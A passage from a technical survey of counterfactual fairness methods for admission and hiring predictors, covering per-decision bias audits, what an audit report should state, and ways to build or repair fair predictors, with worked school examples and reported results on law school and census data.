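*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method of this kind. It divides the inputs into merit features, such as education, and protected proxies, which are the protected attributes and inputs that closely stand in for them. It sets the proxies to the values of the group with the higher success rate, keeps the merit features, and scores the candidate again. The difference between the scores measures the bias, and the method flags any decision that changes. It runs the predictor twice per person and doesn't need a causal model.

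Barach tested the method on census data, treating an income above $50,000 as success in a job application. An ordinary predictor was trained on these data, and its inputs included sex, race and an indicator for being over 40. The method flagged 8.0 percent of decisions. In 0.9 percent of all cases, a rejected person would have advanced with different protected attributes, so most of the flagged people had benefited from theirs.

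In one case, a rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. Barach explains such changes with a simplified linear model, which attributed about 21.5 of the 38 points to sex, age and race. The rest came from the difference between the linear model and the real predictor.

Barach also reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55 percent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 percent when reviewing by group membership. However, the two runs already show which rejections would change, so a reviewer could review those directly. They make up less than 1 percent of the decisions.

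The main weakness of an input-only audit is that it leaves the merit features unchanged even if A affected them. The school's rule uses only X, so editing A on the applicant's record changes nothing and the rule passes, although X contains a four-point penalty. The corrected rule uses X + 4A. Changing A from 1 to 0 while leaving X at 72 lowers the corrected score from 76 to 72, so the audit flags the correction as a bias in the applicant's favour. Under the school's causal model, the audit gets both rules wrong.

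Barach saw signs of this problem in the census data. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's success rate from 8 percent of men's to 45 percent, still below the 80 percent that an American rule of thumb for hiring requires. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features, such as education and working hours, that are related to the protected attributes. Barach notes that the paper's method does not describe causes outside the predictor, covers only the proxies it is given, and produces "a signal, not a verdict".

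Input-only audits suit cases where the auditor wants to change the input itself, such as the name at the top of an essay that a language model grades.

### What an audit report must state

The corrected score can pass or fail depending on how the auditor treats luck, so describing a predictor only as "counterfactually fair" leaves the report incomplete. The table lists what the report should include, filled in for the school's original rule.

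| Item | Entry for the school |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Admits applicants with X ≥ 74. It is not random and does not use A. |
| Meaning of a change in A | Whether A stands for the name a marker sees or for a characteristic the applicant has had since birth. |
| Causal model | A lowers the score by four points and does not affect knowledge. No hidden cause links A to the score. |
| Evidence for the model | Repeat sittings show that knowledge accounts for half of the variance within each group. An unbiased second test shows no group difference in knowledge. |
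| What stays the same | Knowledge. The report gives results with luck replayed and with luck redrawn, and names the expert who judged which is more plausible. |
| Criterion and tolerance | Equal distributions, with no tolerance because the model is exact. A real audit would allow for estimation error. |
| Result for the rule | At the same level of knowledge, scores average four points lower with A = 1. With luck replayed, 18 percent of rejected applicants with A = 1 would have been admitted. |
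| Result for the applicant | Certain admission with A = 0 if all luck carries over, and a 44 percent chance if none does. Admission is more likely than not if over a third carries over. |
| Checks | The number of decisions that change when the auditor redraws luck and leaves A alone, and the result for a predictor known to be fair. |
| What the data cannot settle | How much of the applicant's luck would have carried over. |

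The results for the rule and for the applicant need separate entries because they can support different conclusions. The school's rule fails no matter how the auditor treats luck, but whether the applicant would have been admitted depends on how much luck carries over to the counterfactual.

If the data can only narrow an effect to a range, the report should give the whole range for each group of people, because a single average can hide effects in opposite directions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* reports ranges this way for defendants with different charges and criminal records.

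The report should also describe any input-only test as a test of how the predictor uses its inputs. For the school's original rule, such a test would support the claim that changing the recorded A does not change the decision, but it would not justify telling the applicant that A made no difference.

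## Building or repairing a predictor under each assumption

The school's rule fails the audit however the auditor treats luck, so the school must replace or repair it. Suppose it predicts each applicant's first-year mark and admits those with the highest predictions. The school must again choose what to hold fixed, because that choice determines which parts of an applicant's record it can fairly use.

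### Averaging over the latent variable

Kusner and colleagues call their method for building a fair predictor FairLearning. The predictor may use only latent variables and observed features that A does not affect. For the school, the method has four steps:

1. For each past student, draw many values of knowledge, K, from its distribution given the student's score and A.
2. Copy the student's record once for each draw, and add the drawn K to the copy.
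3. Train a predictor on all the copies, with K as the input and the first-year mark as the target.
4. For a new applicant, work out the distribution of K given their score and A, and report the predictor's average output over that distribution.

The score and A are used to infer K but are not inputs to the predictor. For the applicant who scored 72, K has mean 0.6 and variance 0.5, so most of the values of K in the average lie between about −0.1 and 1.3.

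The first step can make the forecasts too close to the average. Suppose the first-year mark equals K plus unrelated noise. Each student's K is drawn using their score but not their first-year mark, so the drawn K is only loosely related to that mark. The trained predictor then returns 0.5K, and the applicant's average forecast is 0.3, although the best forecast from their score is 0.6. The school can correct this by also using past students' first-year marks when it draws their K. The correction doesn't change the order of the applicants.

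### Training on residuals

If the school assumes that everything unobserved stays the same when A changes, it needs no draws. It subtracts each group's average score from its members' scores and trains an ordinary predictor on the residuals. The applicant's residual is six points, and the forecast is again 0.6.

With a single score, the two methods use the same information, because the best estimate of K is the residual divided by ten. They differ when the school has several marks, because FairLearning compresses them all into K and discards the remaining variation as chance. A predictor trained on residuals can give each mark its own weight, so it can also use traits other than K that help predict the outcome.

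Suppose the school has two tests, with residuals K + e₁ and K + e₂ after rescaling. Half the variance of e₁ comes from reading speed, which also raises first-year marks half as much as knowledge does. The best estimate of K gives each residual a weight of one third. A predictor trained on the residuals gives the first a weight of 0.57 and the second 0.22, because the first also contains information about reading speed. This explains how Fair Add could predict law school grades slightly better than Fair K.

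The extra information is fair to use only if applicants would have had the same reading speed with a different A. Under the deterministic assumption, they would have had the same reading speed and made the same lucky guesses.

### When averaging makes a fair predictor unfair

FairLearning can produce an unfair predictor even when the causal model is correct. Suppose a test measures knowledge more precisely in one group than in the other:

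X = cA + K + s·e

K and e are independent standard normal variables, and c is the direct effect of A. The noise size s is 0.5 in the group with A = 0 and 1 in the group with A = 1. A predictor that returned K itself would be fair, because A does not affect K. The school has to estimate K, however, and the best estimate is

(X − cA) / (1 + s²)

The divisor is 1.25 in the first group and 2 in the second. Since e averages zero, people with K = 1 receive an average estimate of 1/1.25 = 0.8 in the first group and 1/2 = 0.5 in the second. The noisier the test, the more the estimate relies on the population average, which is zero. This harms knowledgeable people in the second group but helps those with little knowledge, whose average estimate at K = −1 is −0.5, compared with −0.8 in the first group.

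Lemma 1 does not prevent this because it covers a function of K, whereas FairLearning outputs an average calculated from X and A. Changing A alters both the score and its weight in the estimate.

The problem disappears if s is the same in both groups, as in the school's original model, or if the school can recover K exactly. More testing also helps. Averaging four sittings with independent luck cuts the second group's noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the same as for a single sitting in the first group. Students with K = 1 in both groups then receive 0.8 on average.

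Leaving out the divisor does not solve the problem. Among people with K = 1, X − cA averages 1 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. If the school admitted everyone above 1.5, it would admit 16 percent of these people in the first group and 31 percent in the second.

The school could instead divide each residual by its group's standard deviation, as the predictor in Silva's counterexample does. This equalises the groups' overall distributions, but people with K = 1 still average 0.89 in one group and 0.71 in the other. This repair is right only if people would keep their rank when A changes.

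### Combining the actual and the counterfactual prediction

If everything unobserved stays the same, the school can also repair a predictor it already has. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove which fair predictor is the most accurate under this assumption. They assume that A is independent of the background variables and that the features and A together determine those variables exactly. Each person then has a single counterfactual record. For two groups, the best fair prediction is

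p(a) f(x, a) + p(a′) f(x′, a′)

where f is the best ordinary predictor, x′ is the person's counterfactual record, and p(a) is the share of people with A = a. Someone who starts from the counterfactual record gets the same two predictions with the same weights, so the result does not depend on A.

If the school uses the test score as its prediction and the groups are the same size, the applicant gets 74, the average of 72 and 76.

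Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy any fair predictor must lose. For squared error, the loss is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared difference that A makes to the expected outcome, with the background variables held fixed. If A lowers the outcome by four points and the groups are equal in size, the loss is 0.25 × 4² = 4, which is the square of the two-point correction that each person receives. If A makes no difference to the outcome, no accuracy is lost. Accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, so where A lowers them unfairly, part of the loss comes simply from removing that bias.

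*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* gives the mean squared errors of several predictors that are fair when the latent variables stay fixed:

| Predictor | Simulated data | Law school data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.377 | 0.758 |
| Latent variables only | 1.112 | 0.829 |
| Average of actual and counterfactual predictions | 0.826 | 0.828 |

On the law school data, making the predictor fair raises its error by about 9 percent, whichever method the school uses. On the simulated data, which come from a nonlinear causal model, averaging the two predictions loses much less accuracy than using the latent variables alone.

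The same paper adapts this idea to prediction sets. Standard conformal prediction scores each possible outcome by how badly it fits the prediction, and the set contains the outcomes that score below a threshold chosen on held-out data. The fair version combines the scores from a person's actual and counterfactual records, for instance by averaging them. If the two predictions are 72 and 76, an outcome of 75 is three points from one and one point from the other, so its average score is 2. Swapping the two records does not change the combined score, so the person gets the same set under either value of A.

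On the law school data, this removed the disparity between each student's two sets, which had been 0.405. The intervals grew from an average length of 2.85 to 3.11 and still contained 90 percent of the actual grades. Retraining a fair predictor gave slightly shorter intervals of about 2.96, so the new method's main advantage is that the school can keep its existing predictor.

### Ranking people within a group and latent level

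If only the latent variable stays the same, no single counterfactual record exists to combine with the actual one. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* compares whole distributions instead. The method adjusts the output of an existing predictor in three steps:

1. Find the people who have the same latent value V = v, and separate them by group.
2. Rank the person's prediction among those in their own group.
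3. Find the prediction at that rank in every group, and average these predictions, weighted by group size.

With two groups, the formula is

fair prediction = w₀Q₀(r) + w₁Q₁(r), where r = F_a(f(x, a))

F_a(t) is the share of people with A = a and V = v whose prediction is at most t. Conversely, Q₀ and Q₁ return the prediction at a given rank in each group. The weights w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population.

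Suppose again that other tests show that the applicant's K is 0.6. Among people with this K, scores average 69 if A = 1 and 73 if A = 0, with a standard deviation of five points in both groups. The applicant's score of 72 is higher than about 73 percent of scores in their group, and a score of 76 has the same rank in the other group. If the groups are equal in size, the repaired score is 74. If 80 percent of people had A = 0, it would be 75.2.

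At K = 0.6, the repaired scores average 71 in both groups. With a threshold of 74, everyone with this K has a 27 percent chance of admission. Before the repair, the chance was 16 percent for applicants with A = 1 and 42 percent for those with A = 0. The school would have to lower its threshold to 72 to give both groups a 42 percent chance.

Among fair predictors, this one has the smallest average squared distance from the best ordinary predictor, provided the method starts from that predictor. As in the conditional parity result, V must be independent of A and recoverable. The school must also be allowed to use A for prediction. The predictions must be bounded and vary continuously within each group and latent level, so the school should apply the method to its scores, not its yes/no decisions. The guarantees for limited data also require the distribution of predictions to change gradually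 with V.

The school can also choose a partial repair. To leave a share α of the original unfairness, it gives the original prediction a weight of √α and the fair prediction a weight of 1 − √α. With α = 0.25, both weights are 0.5, so the applicant's score is 73, halfway between 72 and 74. This repair reduces accuracy by a quarter as much as a full repair would.

### Why the method needs a lot of data

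When V is continuous, the method divides its range into L intervals, as in the test for conditional parity. Grouping people with different latent values in one interval causes an error proportional to 1/L, and having few people in each interval causes an estimation error proportional to √(L/n) for n records. The two errors balance when L is proportional to the cube root of n. The total error is then proportional to n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times as many records.

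Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In their proof, predictions fall into two separate clusters. One group has half of its people in each cluster at every latent level. In the other group, the share in the upper cluster varies with V in J small bumps, each slightly above or slightly below one half. To match ranks correctly, a method has to determine whether each bump goes up or down.

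The distributions can change only gradually, so a bump cannot be taller than about 1/J. Each bump affects only about n/J people, so random variation hides any bump shorter than about √(J/n). Setting these two heights equal makes J proportional to n^(1/3), with bumps about n^(−1/3) high. A method that gets a bump's direction wrong assigns about that share of people to the wrong cluster, and the error for each of them is large.

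The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. For two groups, predictions between −1 and 1, and a smoothness constant of 1, the paper's bound on unfairness is smaller than the largest possible unfairness only with about 2.6 million records. The method did much better in a simulation, where its unfairness was below 0.00001 with about 2,000 records. It became unreliable when one group made up less than about 5 percent of the data.

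### Results on simulated and law school data

The researchers compared three fair predictors on simulated data. The first table shows each result as a multiple of the result for an ordinary predictor:

| Predictor | Prediction error | Counterfactual unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variable only | 110.67 | 0.00 |
| Equal overall distributions | 85.34 | 0.25 |
| Ranking within latent levels | 100.99 | 0.00 |

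The errors look large because the ordinary predictor's error was only 0.0058. The outcome was nearly identical to a feature that equalled V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other. The predictor that used only V could not use the noise, which helped predict the outcome. Ranking within latent levels removed the effect of V and kept the noise, which reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.59. Equalising the overall distributions gave a lower error, 0.49, but matched high values of V in one group with low values in the other.

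On the law school data, the researchers estimated the latent variable in two ways. They used the Level 2 model of Kusner and colleagues, and an autoencoder that had no penalty for containing information about race. These figures are also multiples of the ordinary predictor's results:

| Latent estimate | Predictor | Prediction error | Counterfactual unfairness | Departure from demographic parity |
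|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 model | Latent variable only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Level 2 model | Equal overall distributions | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
| Level 2 model | Ranking within latent levels | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Latent variable only | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
| Autoencoder | Equal overall distributions | 1.024 | 16.600 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Ranking within latent levels | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

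With the Level 2 estimate, the ranking method removed about 99 percent of the measured unfairness and increased the error by 5 percent. With the autoencoder, it left 20 percent of the unfairness and 77 percent of the departure from demographic parity. (The appendix results quoted earlier come from another set of runs, in which 29 percent of the unfairness remained.) The error hardly rose because leakage left the method little to correct. The figure of 16.6 reflects a very small starting unfairness of about 0.0005.

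These results have two weaknesses. First, the Level 2 estimate of each student's knowledge used their first-year grade, the outcome being predicted. A school would not have that grade when choosing whom to admit, so its prediction errors could be larger. Second, the unfairness measure compares students with the same estimated latent value. A predictor that uses only this estimate gives them all the same output, so it appears fair even if the estimate is more precise in one group, as in the example with unequal noise.

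### Methods that do not ask for a causal model

An error in the causal model can also make these predictors unfair. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the car affects salary and is unaffected by race would use it to predict salary, which would let race affect the prediction.

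In another of their examples, one group makes up only 10 percent of the data, and the fitted model misses the effect of race on education. A predictor based on education then appears fair under the fitted model, although changing race would change every prediction. To avoid relying on such a model, Ma and colleagues train a network to generate counterfactual records and make similar predictions for each person's original and counterfactual records. They also penalise the use of features whose relation to the outcome differs between groups.

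*FairPFN* trains a neural network on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. Each model generates people's features and outcomes, including the effects of the protected attribute A. The training program then removes every arrow from A and recalculates the outcomes, keeping each person's noise the same. The network learns to predict these fair outcomes from the original records. To use the network, a school supplies its data and says which column is A.

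On law school and census income data, changing A altered the network's predictions by less than 0.01 on average. The largest change for one person was below 0.05 on the law school data and 0.2 on the census data, where predictions are probabilities. The researchers calculated these changes from causal graphs they assumed for the two datasets. On simulated data, the average change sometimes reached 0.2 in either direction, mainly with fewer than 250 records. The network reverts to an ordinary classifier when something else in the model causes A, so it would not help with hidden confounding such as the effect of region.

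Even perfect training would not correct for unequal noise. If the fair outcome were K, the network's best prediction would be the average of K given the record, so people with K = 1 would receive predictions of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other.

The fair outcomes appear to be essential to the method. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) tested TabPFN, a general-purpose network that is also trained on simulated causal models, but without fair outcomes as the target. Fairness improved only moderately and inconsistently, particularly when the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself.

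### What each method loses if its noise assumption is wrong

| Method | What it assumes stays the same | What it loses if the other assumption is true |
|---|---|---|
| FairLearning | The latent variable | Accuracy, because it ignores noise that it could fairly have used |
| Training on residuals | Everything unobserved | Equal predictions for each person |
| Combining actual and counterfactual predictions | Everything unobserved | Equal predictions for each person, and the proof that no fair predictor is more accurate |
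| Fair conformal prediction | Everything unobserved | Identical sets for each person, but not the chance that a set contains the true outcome |
| Ranking within latent levels | The latent variable | Nothing at the level of groups, but it does not guarantee equal predictions for each person |
| *FairPFN* | Everything unobserved | It has no formal guarantee, and its training outcomes are no longer the right ones |

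The residual methods can still give both groups the same distribution of predictions at each level of knowledge if the residuals have the same distribution in both groups at that level. They do in the school's original model, but not when the noise is unequal. Conformal prediction keeps its coverage even if the counterfactuals in its scoring rule are wrong, because it applies the same rule to everybody.

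With one test and equal noise, the choice of method hardly matters to the school because FairLearning, residuals, and the average of the actual and counterfactual predictions all rank applicants by X + 4A. Ranking within latent levels gives the same order if the school knows K from other evidence. With several features, the noise may raise predictions in one group and lower them in the other. The predictor K + (1 − 2A)e is an extreme case. It already satisfies conditional parity, so ranking within latent levels leaves it unchanged, although changing A would still change individual predictions.

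Generali Lince and colleagues found this difference when they compared their method with that of Zhou and colleagues on law school data. Both used the same latent estimates and the same deterministic counterfactuals:

| Predictor | Prediction error | Unfairness within latent levels | Average change in a person's prediction when A changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.032 | 0.002 | 0.136 |
| Latent variable only | 1.095 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
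| Zhou and colleagues | 1.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ranking within latent levels | 1.038 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

The ranking method raised the error by 0.6 percent, while Zhou and colleagues' method raised it by 2.4 percent. But the ranking method also increased the average change for individuals, from 0.136 to 0.148. The ordinary predictor was already close to fair within latent levels, so the ranking method had little to repair. The latent estimates also fell into clusters, which violated the method's assumption that predictions are continuous.

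A school that expects applicants to ask what would have happened to them, with their luck unchanged, should therefore accept the extra 1.8 percentage points of error. If it only wants equal chances for people with the same knowledge, it can repair the predictor with less error by using the ranking method.
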